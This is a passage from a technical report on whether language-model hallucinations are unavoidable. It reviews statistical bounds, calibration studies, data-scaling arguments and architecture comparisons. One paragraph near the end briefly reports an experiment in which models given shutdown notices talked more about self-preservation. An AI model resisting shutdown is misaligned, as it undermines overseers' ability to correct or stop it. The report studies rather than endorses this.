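For arbitrary facts, OpenAI's preprint turns the inequality into a formula that anyone can compute from the training data. Let c be a prompt, such as a question about one person's birthday, and let E_c be the set of wrong answers to it. Nature picks the right answer to each prompt at random, independently of all the others. The training data are N pairs of prompts and responses, some of which may be "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

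err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

The proof treats birthdays absent from the training data as if they were chosen after training, since training cannot depend on them. No classifier can then do better than a coin toss on people it has not seen, so err_iiv is at least about half of the missing mass. The factor of 2 in the general inequality cancels the half, and Turing's estimate lets us replace the missing mass with sr.

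With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.005. If the singleton rate is 0.20, the floor depends on N as follows.

| Birthday examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Floor on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 − δ |

The floor rises with N only because a larger sample makes Turing's estimate more reliable. The table holds the singleton rate at 0.20, but in practice the rate may change as the training set grows.

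In the popular version of this result, which also appears in the preprint's introduction, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data. That is a fair summary when N is very large and δ is close to zero. With a million examples, the theorem guarantees an error rate of only some figure below 10%, and with 100,000 it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is weaker for smaller datasets, but that doesn't mean models trained on less data make fewer errors.

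The 20% in the popular version is a share of training examples, not of people. If 100 million examples cover 25 million people, of whom 20 million appear once and 5 million many times, the singleton rate is 20%, although 80% of the people appear only once. The error rate is a share of answers, and it assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training data mention them. It would be lower for users who mostly ask about celebrities and higher for users who ask about their neighbours.

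The theorem's unavoidable errors concern people the training data missed, not the singletons, which only indicate how many such people there are. The preprint describes a calibrated model that remembers every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses at random for everyone else. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 0.20, its error rate is at most about 0.201, so no proof could raise the floor much above 0.18. Real models may also forget facts they have seen only once, which would add errors.

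Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not eliminate the minimum hallucination rate. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of that text did. But someone who writes "I don't know when she was born" is saying what they themselves don't know, which has little to do with which birthdays the model has seen.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

Training text also contains errors. According to the preprint, these would only make matters worse, since models also repeat falsehoods they have read. This is plausible but not part of the theorem. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious and allow that the messiness of real text, such as documents with several facts in them, might lower the minimum error rate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no notion of truth apart from the source. A popular myth that appears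 in the source therefore counts as a fact, while a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source would never produce it.

Assuming that answers follow no pattern is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for many other facts. Kalai and Vempala concede that a model might learn the habits of people who eat the same lunch every day. Their theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so a model has almost no chance of producing a true statement it hasn't seen.

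Uzunoglu and colleagues studied a task in which some answers are far more plausible than others. They gave models a set of chemical elements and a description of a material's properties and structure, and asked for its exact formula. They built training sets of 10,000 examples and varied the share of singletons, examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. They tested the models on formulas that first appeared in a public database after the training examples had been collected. Both gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it produced more correct formulas when trained on a higher share of singletons. The trend persisted when the researchers fixed the number of different combinations at 5,000, so greater variety in the training sets does not fully explain it.

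In tests of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, correct new formulas and hallucinations both increased with the singleton share. So the missing mass is better seen as a measure of how many new statements to expect, true or false, than as a count of errors. If each plausible new candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes such candidates will make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination. A guess at a stranger's birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being true, so almost all new statements of that kind will be errors.

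The birthday theorem also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact. A model may divide its probability between "born on 3 July", "her birthday is July 3rd" and many other wordings, each of which could fall below the threshold even when the model has learned the date. The preprint avoids this problem by fixing the format of the answer. Kalai and Vempala instead define probabilities over meanings, but it is not obvious that pretraining, which works on tokens, produces calibration at that level. For example, old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated on words but mostly produced gibberish.

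In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence that a language model's confidence often matches its accuracy. For each question, they drew 50 answers from a model, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, it should be right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on four sets of mathematics and trivia questions, with models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

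These tests compare confidence with accuracy on questions that have known answers, while δ compares how often the model and its source produce certain statements. The tests therefore don't measure δ directly, but their results make it more likely that base models are close to calibrated in the way the theorems require.

Post-trained models were often poorly calibrated, and most of them were overconfident. Calibration was also poor on mathematics when models reasoned step by step before answering. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained only to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between answers was not. OpenAI had similarly found that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and became less so after reinforcement learning.

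For a typical chatbot, then, δ may be large, and the theorem may give no floor. OpenAI's preprint accordingly describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. But losing calibration does not by itself make a model truthful, since an overconfident model can still guess. Das and Srivastava prove that, when all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, even an uncalibrated model will very probably hallucinate if it produces statements absent from its training data. To avoid this, the model has to abstain or produce only statements it has seen.

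### Miao and Kearns's experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts repeat in the training data to test the effect on hallucination. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. They repeated some facts far more often than others, drew 10,000 statements to train each model, and had it generate another 10,000. They counted any generated statement that did not match a real entry as a hallucination.

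As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. The lower figure is consistent with the theorem only if these models were badly miscalibrated, and Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They used the inequality as a guide and did not check it term by term, because the strength of the relationship varied a lot between types of model.

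The bigram test has another weakness. A bigram model can pair an actor with a real co-star and then add a film in which only the co-star appeared. This happens because the model's choice of film doesn't depend on the actor, not because the training data lacked a fact. Some of the rise may therefore come from the model's design. Miao and Kearns report that models using more of the preceding text hallucinated less but showed the same overall pattern.

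They then fine-tuned four small transformers (two T5 models and two versions of GPT-2) on invented biographies that gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. Each training set had 10,000 biographies, and the singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less.

To study miscalibration separately, they kept the singleton rate fixed and made the model overconfident about a few facts. In the main test, on the smaller T5 model with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. Hallucinations in freely generated text fell by about 40%. The theorem would predict this drop, since a model that favours facts it has learned well makes fewer guesses. The model's accuracy at completing specific facts stayed about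 the same, while that of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

The method was less reliable on GPT-2, whose design is closer to today's chatbots. Repeating facts at the start of training reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, but repeating them late made hallucinations more common. The theorem does not explain why timing matters. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start producing the repeated facts unprompted.

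These models are tiny by current standards, and invented biographies are much tidier than web text. The experiments support the direction of the theorem's prediction better than its exact numbers. Because every set of biographies was the same size, the experiments show the effect of repeating facts more often, not of collecting more text.

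## Does the error rate fall to zero as the training set grows?

A growing training set cannot increase the missing mass, because a statement that has appeared once never becomes unseen again. If the hallucination rate tracks the missing mass, enough text should make hallucinations arbitrarily rare. Theorists have proved some results that seem to support this conclusion and others that seem to contradict it. Most of the conflict disappears if we separate how often a model produces a new statement from how often its new statements are false.

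### A bound that weakens as the data grow

Kalai and Vempala proved several versions of their theorem, and one of them seemed to leave room for a cure by data. The version described earlier relies on two assumptions about the statements absent from the training data. Regular Facts means that, as far as anyone can tell from the training data, each of them is equally likely to be true. Regular Probabilities means that each has the same expected frequency in the source. Without Regular Probabilities, Kalai and Vempala could prove only a weaker bound, which Das and Srivastava write as

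hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − K(n + 1)/(δ|U|)

where K is the largest possible number of true statements, n is the number of training statements, |U| is the number of possible statements (true or false) that the training data lack, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 possible statements are true and the training data contain 800 of the true ones. Then |U| is 999,200 and n is at least 800. If we accept a 5% chance of failure, the last term is at least 16. No rate can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. It stops being useful after about 50 training statements.

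The last term grows because a calibrated model may average over any group of statements to which it gives equal probability. If a group contains both seen and unseen statements, averaging can move probability from unseen truths to seen ones, so the model produces fewer new statements than expected from the missing mass. The proof bounds this shift by the number of seen statements times the highest expected frequency of any unseen one. Regular Probabilities keeps that frequency very low, but Regular Facts alone does not, so the bound grows with n. This growth is a weakness of the proof, not evidence that more data helps, but it left open the possibility that more data does help.

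### Das and Srivastava's theorem

Das and Srivastava closed this gap by looking at the model's own output. Let g(U) be the innovation rate, the probability that the model outputs a statement absent from its training data, and let g(H) be its hallucination rate. If at most K statements are true and Regular Facts holds, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

for any δ between K/|U| and 1. The size of the training set does not appear in this formula, and the model need not be calibrated.

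The proof starts from Regular Facts, under which every unseen statement has the same chance q of being true. The expected number of unseen truths is therefore q|U|. This cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. The expected true share of the model's new output is q, no matter how the model divides that output among the unseen statements. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of the new output is at most K/(δ|U|), and the rest is false.

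In the example above, K/(δ|U|) is 1,000/(0.05 × 999,200), or about 2.0%. With 95% probability, at least about 98% of the model's new output is false. The actual share is even higher, because the theorem allows for up to 1,000 truths among the new statements, although the model has already seen 800 of them. With only 200 truths left among the 999,200 statements, the same argument gives 99.6%.

The remaining 5% covers cases where the model guesses correctly by luck. For example, a model could put all its new output on a single unseen statement. That statement would be true at most 0.1% of the time, but if it were true, the model would not hallucinate at all. Das and Srivastava therefore prove a second, much lower bound that holds with higher probability. With a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, or 99.9% here, g(H) is at least g(U)/(K + 1). This bound holds because the few unseen truths cannot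 account for all of the new output if the model spreads it thinly, and if the model concentrates it on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

They conclude that "increasing the amount of training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once innovation occurs". The condition "once innovation occurs" matters because the theorem fixes the share of new statements that are false, but not the rate at which the model produces new statements. If more text brought the innovation rate down from 20% to 2%, the hallucination rate would fall from about 20% to about 2%, and the theorem would hold in both cases.

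Das and Srivastava prove that the innovation rate is at least the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus the miscalibration. With a missing mass of 20% and K = 1,000, this lower bound is only 0.02% for a perfectly calibrated model. The formula doesn't include n either, but the missing mass depends on n.

In a small experiment, they also trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews of at most 20 words each. These models choose each word based on the few words before it, and the experiment varied how many preceding words they used. The innovation rate was the share of generated texts that did not appear among the reviews. To measure hallucination, they labelled about 900 generated texts by hand and asked four language models whether each text was a review. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate.

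This is weak evidence about false statements, because the judges decided whether a text could pass as a review, not whether it was true. An n-gram model often fails that test by writing gibberish, which is not a hallucination in the sense used here. In a separate test on Miao and Kearns's invented biographies, the two rates were exactly equal, as Das and Srivastava expected for data with so little structure. Models that used at least three preceding items rarely produced anything new. Neither test varied the amount of training data.

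### How fast the missing mass shrinks

For a model that is close to calibrated, the question is now how quickly the missing mass falls. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that memorises every item it sees and fails only on items it has not seen. If item i has probability θᵢ, the chance that the next item is new after n examples is

θ₁(1 − θ₁)ⁿ + θ₂(1 − θ₂)ⁿ + θ₃(1 − θ₃)ⁿ + …

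Each term is the probability that an item is absent from the first n examples and is the next one drawn. The sum of these terms is the expected missing mass.

If the source contains a million equally common facts, the missing mass after n examples is about e^(−n/1,000,000), so ten million examples would leave about 0.005%. But some real facts are much more common than others. Many kinds of data roughly follow a power law, in which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/kᵃ for some exponent a. The tail of rare items is longer when a is closer to 1.

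After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies well above 1/n and missed most of those well below it. A frequency of 1/n occurs at a rank k proportional to n^(1/a). The items beyond rank k have a combined probability proportional to 1/k^(a−1). Substituting the first expression into the second shows that the missing mass falls in proportion to

n^(−(1 − 1/a))

which agrees with Hutter's result. The exponent a therefore makes an enormous difference.

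| Exponent a | 100 times more data divides the missing mass by | Data needed to halve the missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | 10 | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 32 times as much |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 2,048 times as much |

According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of factual recall, a power law with an exponent above 1 is a good approximation of how often concepts come up in natural language. The exponent for facts may differ, because people can mention a concept without stating a particular fact about it. Reducing the missing mass from 20% to 1% would take about 3.2 million times as much data if the exponent were 1.25, and 400 times as much if it were 2. A developer who already trains on much of the public web might conceivably get part of the way to a 400-fold increase, but could not come close to a 3.2-million-fold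 one.

Words behave similarly. According to *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), word frequencies in natural text have an exponent close to 1, and the number of distinct words keeps growing as the text gets longer, but more slowly than the text. If the number of distinct items grows as n^(1/a), new items appear at a rate proportional to n^(−(1 − 1/a)), the same formula as above.

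Kalai and Vempala remark that, under power laws, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once even as datasets grow. This is a fraction of the distinct entities, so the singleton rate, which is a share of all n training examples, can still fall toward zero. At a = 2, about half of the distinct facts in any large dataset appear only once, but the number of distinct facts grows only as the square root of n, so singletons make up an ever smaller share of the training examples.

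The missing mass of a fixed source always tends to zero, whether or not the frequencies follow a power law, for the same reason that Suzuki and colleagues' rote memoriser eventually succeeds. It therefore does not by itself make hallucinations structural under this report's definition, which allows unlimited data. It can still make them very persistent in practice, because developers have a limited supply of data.

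### Facts that more of the same text does not supply

Kalai and Vempala's model assumes a world that does not change. In reality, people ask about elections, prices and deaths that occurred after developers collected the training text. Suppose that 2% of questions concern such events and that the model guesses an answer to each. Nearly all of these guesses will be wrong if there are many plausible answers, so the overall error rate will be roughly

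0.02 + C × n^(−(1 − 1/a))

for some constant C. The second term falls to zero as n grows, but the first does not. Ten times more text from the same years would leave it unchanged. Collecting newer text and retraining would help with the events it covers, but further events will happen before users ask their next questions. This floor depends on how old the training data are rather than on how much of them there is.

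The same applies to facts that nobody writes down. Many people's birthdays appear in no public text. If users ask for these birthdays, the source will never contain the answers, and a model that always guesses will nearly always be wrong. The missing mass of the source may still be close to zero, because it includes only statements that the source might produce. A low missing mass therefore implies a low error rate only if people's questions resemble the training text.

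These two floors on the error rate are structural in the sense defined here, and their height depends on what users ask. Neither would apply to a model that answers only questions about well-known events before its training date. Both also require that the model guess when it doesn't have the answer.

### Facts that follow patterns

Regular Facts fails in the opposite direction for systematic facts, which a learner can work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example 572 < 120523. Probably few people have ever written this inequality down, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can state it and many others like it without error. Such a model may have a high innovation rate and a hallucination rate of zero. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on systematic facts.

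Between these extremes lie facts that are partly predictable, and Das and Srivastava extend their theorem to them. If no unseen statement is more than r times as likely to be true as the average one, the bound becomes

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − rK/(δ|U|))

In the earlier example, the guaranteed false share drops from 98% to 80% when r is 10, and the guarantee disappears when r is 50. The bound allows for a model that exploits such differences, though a model need not do so. The new materials that models discovered in Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments are the kind of true innovation it allows.

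Patterns in the data can also change how fast errors fall. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's memoriser with a learner that must infer hidden rules. In its artificial data, a label expands into smaller symbols, which expand again over several levels. The error stays high until the learner has seen enough examples to infer the rules, then drops. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to v × mᴸ, where v is the number of symbols, m is the number of ways to expand each one and L is the number of levels.

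A set of rules with 8 symbols, 4 ways to expand each symbol into a pair, and 3 levels can generate 8 × 4⁷ = 131,072 different inputs. A learner that memorises would have to see nearly all of them, but one that infers the rules needs on the order of v × mᴸ = 8 × 4³ = 512. More text therefore reduces errors about things that follow rules much more effectively than errors about arbitrary facts.

### True output from a narrow range

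*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) examines what a learner could do with an endless supply of true examples and no information about how often each one occurs. It models the problem as a game in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings, which we can think of as the true statements. An adversary picks a language from a countable list that the learner knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner tries to output a string from the language that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct.

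Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable list of languages, the learner can eventually stop making errors, even if it never works out which language the adversary chose.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines an algorithm in which the learner discards every candidate language that lacks a string it has seen. From the rest, it builds a chain in which each language contains the next, and it outputs a new string from the last language in the chain it has considered so far. After a finite time, the true language is in the chain. Every later language is a subset of the true one, so any string the learner picks from those languages is correct.

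Suppose, for example, that the language is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all those from some starting point upwards. A learner has seen −3, 0, 5 and 12. It can safely output 13, since every remaining candidate contains it. If it always outputs one more than the highest number so far, it will never be wrong. But it cannot tell whether −4 belongs to the language, because the numbers might start at −3. To avoid error it has to leave out −4 and everything below it. If the language is all whole numbers, then however many examples the learner sees, it will still leave out infinitely many correct answers.

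An adversary can prevent even a cleverer learner from covering the whole language without errors. The proof adapts an argument that Kleinberg and Mullainathan use for identification. The adversary shows numbers from −1 upwards until the learner's range of possible outputs is exactly the numbers from −1 upwards. It then shows −2 and continues upwards until the range expands to match, then shows −3, and so on. If the range ever stops expanding, the learner fails on the language that starts at the lowest number shown. If the range always expands, the adversary eventually shows every whole number, and the learner's range has fallen short of the true language infinitely many times.

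Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a general version of this result. They use "breadth" for the ability to produce every true string that was not in the training data. For any list of candidates from which the true language cannot be identified, no generator that writes one token at a time can achieve breadth without hallucinating. This result covers current language models. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, studied the same question, and later work extended the impossibility to all generators. If the learner does not need breadth and the training strings are random draws, the probability that it can produce any false string falls exponentially with the number of training strings.

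Full breadth is a demanding standard, though. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* reports that Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that, for every countable list of languages, makes only finitely many errors and over time outputs at least half of the target language. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary can show the rest first and the learner is not allowed to repeat what it has been shown.

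The impossibility theorem supports the claim that the error rate of a model with full breadth never reaches exactly zero, but not the claim that it stays sizeable. Kalavasis and colleagues count a generator as hallucinating if it can output even one false string, however improbable. In the whole-number example, a learner could output a safe number almost always and, one time in a billion, pick at random from all whole numbers, giving each some chance. This learner would have full breadth and a hallucination rate below one in a billion.

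Errors are harder to avoid when the learner must produce certain strings promptly. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) studies learners that must prioritize preferred strings and finds that their errors can become rare but not disappear entirely.

In this framework, the error rate can have a true floor above zero when the collection of candidate languages is uncountable. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* proves that for every rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection of languages for which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one, even with unlimited examples. This result probably does not apply to ordinary facts. Every computer program is a finite text, so programs can recognise only countably many languages, and an uncountable collection must include languages that no program could recognise.

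### What negative examples change

In all of these games, the learner sees only strings that belong to the language. A candidate that is too small will eventually conflict with some example, but one that is too large never will. If the learner wrongly believes that the language contains all whole numbers, no example can correct it.

Negative examples, strings labelled as false, remove this difficulty. Labelling −4 as false rules out every language that contains it. If the learner eventually sees a correct label for every string, it can guess the first candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one will eventually conflict with a label, so the learner will settle on the true language and can then produce all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that this makes breadth without hallucination possible for every countable list of languages.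 They see it as support for post-training with human feedback, in which people mark some of a model's answers as wrong. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest that feedback might reduce hallucinations even if a model continues to innovate.

People may not always have to supply the labels. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes a method that starts with a guess that includes the whole true language and many false strings. Because the false strings vastly outnumber the true ones, a few random samples from this guess are very probably all false, and the learner can use them as negative examples. It then finds a narrower guess that still contains the true language, samples from the overlap of its guesses so far, and repeats. Each round removes some hallucinations without reducing breadth.

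This only works if the learner can infer something about other strings from the false examples. Under Regular Facts, it can infer almost nothing. In the example with 1,000,000 statements, ten random unseen statements would all be false with a probability of about 99.8%, but ruling them out would still leave 999,190 others, and the learner could not tell which 200 are true. Similarly, a model told that a stranger's birthday is not 3 July still has 364 other dates to choose from.

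## Which errors come from the model's design?

A model has trouble giving a stranger's birthday because the date is not in the training text and cannot be inferred from a pattern. Other errors persist even though the training text or the prompt contains everything the model needs. These errors may come from the network's design, the training objective or the way the model produces its answer. The best way to find the cause is to change one of these while keeping the data the same.

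### A model that sees only two words

OpenAI's preprint proves that one old design, the trigram model, has a minimum error rate. Trigram models dominated the field in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. Suppose two openings come up equally often: "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it makes the same prediction for both. If it gives "her mind" a probability of q and "his mind" 1 − q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first opening and q after the second. The average is one half whatever q is, so more training text can't lower it, because the text could change only q.

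The same reasoning applies to facts, although a wrong pronoun is not itself a hallucination. Suppose 100 people come from 100 different towns, and users enter the prompt "X was born in" equally often for each person. A trigram model predicts the next word from only "born in", so it can be right at most 1% of the time.

The preprint also gives a general version. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any model of a given design could achieve on the "Is it valid?" test, with the best possible parameters and threshold. For questions with one right answer among C choices, and no option to abstain,

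err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

In the pronoun example, C is 2 and opt is one half, so the error rate is at least one half. Since opt depends on the model's design and not on the training data, this kind of error is structural under the working definition.

A longer window would help, but it would have to cover the previous eight words to include "She". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10³² sequences of eight words, and most would never appear in the training data of a model that merely counts what follows each one. The transformer's design removes the error, which no amount of data could fix in the short-window model, because it processes far more text at once and can treat similar passages alike.

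### Counting letters

Sometimes a model's design can represent the right answer, but the trained model still fits the task badly. Letter counting may be such a case. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word, checked each letter and concluded that there was one D.

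The model receives the word "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Spelling it out produces single letters, which are easier to compare. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, the data already contained enough to get the count right, and V3 lacked only the intermediate steps. The comparison did not vary the amount of data, so it does not rule out that more text would also have helped V3.

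### The coherence thesis

Ackermann and Emanuilov make a much broader claim about design. They call transformers "coherence engines" that produce text that fits together but have no mechanism for checking whether it is true. They give four reasons. A model generates text one token at a time and must always produce another. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, relates tokens only to other tokens. Pretraining rewards resemblance to human text, and post-training rewards complete answers over refusals.

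Ackermann and Emanuilov illustrate the thesis with a user who tells a model that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. The model may explain the influence at length, even though it gives the right dates for both men when asked directly. They accept that the newest models are less likely to fall for this example, but credit post-training and document search rather than any change in the transformer itself.

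The argument has two weaknesses. First, a model that must produce another token can still produce "I don't know", so this requirement does not force it to state a falsehood. Second, attention is the only one of the four causes specific to transformers. A trigram model also generates one word at a time and learns from human text, so the other three causes cannot show that the errors come from the transformer's design.

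Their evidence is inconclusive. They predict that errors will cluster where people rely on experience of the world, such as the order of events, the mood of a scene or the use of objects. They support this with seven GPT-4 outputs, one per prompt. One prompt places a flashlight in a drawer and batteries on a shelf, and GPT-4 puts the flashlight on the shelf. But they give no failure rates and no comparison with questions where the thesis predicts success. Some outputs are odd fiction rather than false claims, such as one in which a man puts on his coat, picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera.

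They also sent shutdown notices to twelve models, with ten trials for each version of the notice. Adding a fictional history of reasoning made ten of the models talk more about self-preservation, and reminding the models that they have no self or goals reduced such talk in most of them. The experiment shows that a prompt's theme affects what models write. It did not measure factual errors, and all twelve models were transformers.

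Training networks with and without attention on the same data would give stronger evidence. If attention causes hallucinations, the networks without it should hallucinate less. Researchers could also compare questions about, say, the order of events with questions about other facts that are equally common in the training text. If the model's design causes the errors, models should get more of the questions about order wrong, and the gap should remain as the data grow.

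### Replacing attention

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared networks with and without attention, using five pairs of models. Each pair had a Pythia model, which is a transformer, and a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba is a state-space model. It keeps a running summary of fixed size, which it updates with each new token, instead of looking back at every earlier token. Both families were trained on the same tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text.

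The first test used 200 SimpleQA questions and the largest pair of models, which have 2.8 billion parameters each. Each model answered 3 questions correctly, and both got the same 182 wrong. Removing attention therefore did not stop a model from inventing facts, but with scores this low, the test could have missed a modest effect of attention.

They then tested how the models respond to a falsehood in the prompt. They took 111 well-known facts, mostly about capitals, currencies, chemical symbols, books and paintings, and planted a false version of each among unrelated true sentences. The texts had 9 or 31 lines, with the false line at the start, middle or end, which makes 666 trials per model.

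| Sizes (Pythia / Mamba) | Falsehood repeated, out of 666 (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts both models knew, 31-line texts (Pythia / Mamba) |
|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 / 427 | 80 / 28 of 87 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 / 542 | 73 / 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 / 186 | 235 / 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 / 566 | 264 / 210 of 279 |

Pythia repeated the falsehood more often in every pair shown. The table omits the smallest pair because those models often failed to use the planted line even when it was true and they had no other source for the answer. The larger Mamba models could usually use the line. On facts they had not known, Mamba-790M gave the planted true answer 14 times out of 14 and Mamba-2.8B 7 times out of 8. The gap also holds for facts that both models in a pair could state without any text (last column), so it is not just because Mamba knew more.

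Mamba's behaviour varied a lot. It repeated the falsehood less often in longer texts and when the line came in the middle. In the 31-line texts, the four larger Mamba models repeated 67% of false capitals but only 35% of false authors. The rate didn't change steadily with model size, since the 1.4B model repeated the falsehood far less often than the 2.8B one.

These results are less relevant to hallucination than they look, because the prompt was to answer "using ONLY what the text says". If the text gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the correct answer to that prompt. Mamba's answer, "Canberra", is true but doesn't follow the instruction. The test therefore measures how far a model follows its prompt when the prompt conflicts with its training. In practice, a model that follows its prompt closely will benefit from accurate documents and repeat the mistakes in inaccurate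 ones.

Sadi and colleagues note several limits of their study. The two model families differ in more than attention. State-space models are known to be worse at recalling items from a text, so Mamba may have read the planted line less reliably when it conflicted with a stored fact. The check that Mamba-2.8B could read the line used only eight facts. All the models were base models with at most 3 billion parameters, the texts were artificial and in English, and a program scored the answers by matching strings. The researchers did not vary the training data, and they do not claim that design matters more than data.

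### Correcting the first error

Generating text from left to right is another possible cause. Once a model has written a wrong name, it may invent details that fit the name. In their second study, Sadi and colleagues collected three post-trained models' answers to 200 SimpleQA questions and kept 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims. For example, when asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp, GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer and added an employer and a city where he had demonstrated it. The researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one (here, Ichisuke Fujioka) and let the model continue.

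The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. This might mean that the models had the correct information and that their own first mistake led to the later errors. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues supports that idea for other questions. In that work, models gave claims to support wrong answers but rejected the same claims when asked about them separately.

For nearly all of these 111 answers, two controls rule out the possibility that the models knew the correct fact but suppressed it. When the researchers inserted a different wrong fact, such as the name "Shoichi Tanaka", 60.8% of the continuations were free of errors, compared with 54.6% after the correct fact, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they asked each question again from scratch, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly, which suggests that they mostly lacked the fact.

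It is not clear why a different wrong fact helped. It may have broken a chain of details that belonged to the original wrong fact. Selection may also explain part of the drop, because the researchers kept only answers that had elaborated on a mistake. A fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors on average, whatever name it started from. The median continuation had 28 or 29 words in every condition, so the drop was not simply due to shorter text.

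One small model, ALLaM-2-7B, gave 72 of the 111 answers, and the questions were so obscure that the study could hardly have detected cases where a model knew the right answer but failed to give it. Some scorers had also written the paper, although they didn't know which condition each answer came from. On this evidence, left-to-right generation affects how far an error spreads, but the first error comes from missing knowledge, which more data might supply.

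### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example of a design that wastes information in its training data. They found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each worded in 30 ways. Some facts were always worded with the name first, and others with the description first.

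| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When prompted with the description, a model trained on statements that put the name first gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. The failure was the same for models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

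The likely reason is that next-token training on "A is B" adjusts the probability of B given A but doesn't train the model to predict A from B.

More data of the same kind did not help. Berglund and colleagues enlarged the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples and got the same result. They also included other facts in both orders, hoping the model would learn to reverse facts in general, but it didn't. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry ran a stronger test in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). They trained small models from scratch on 39,800 short sentences that gave nearly every fact in both directions, leaving out the reverse of only 200. After ordinary next-token training, the models still answered almost none of those 200 correctly.

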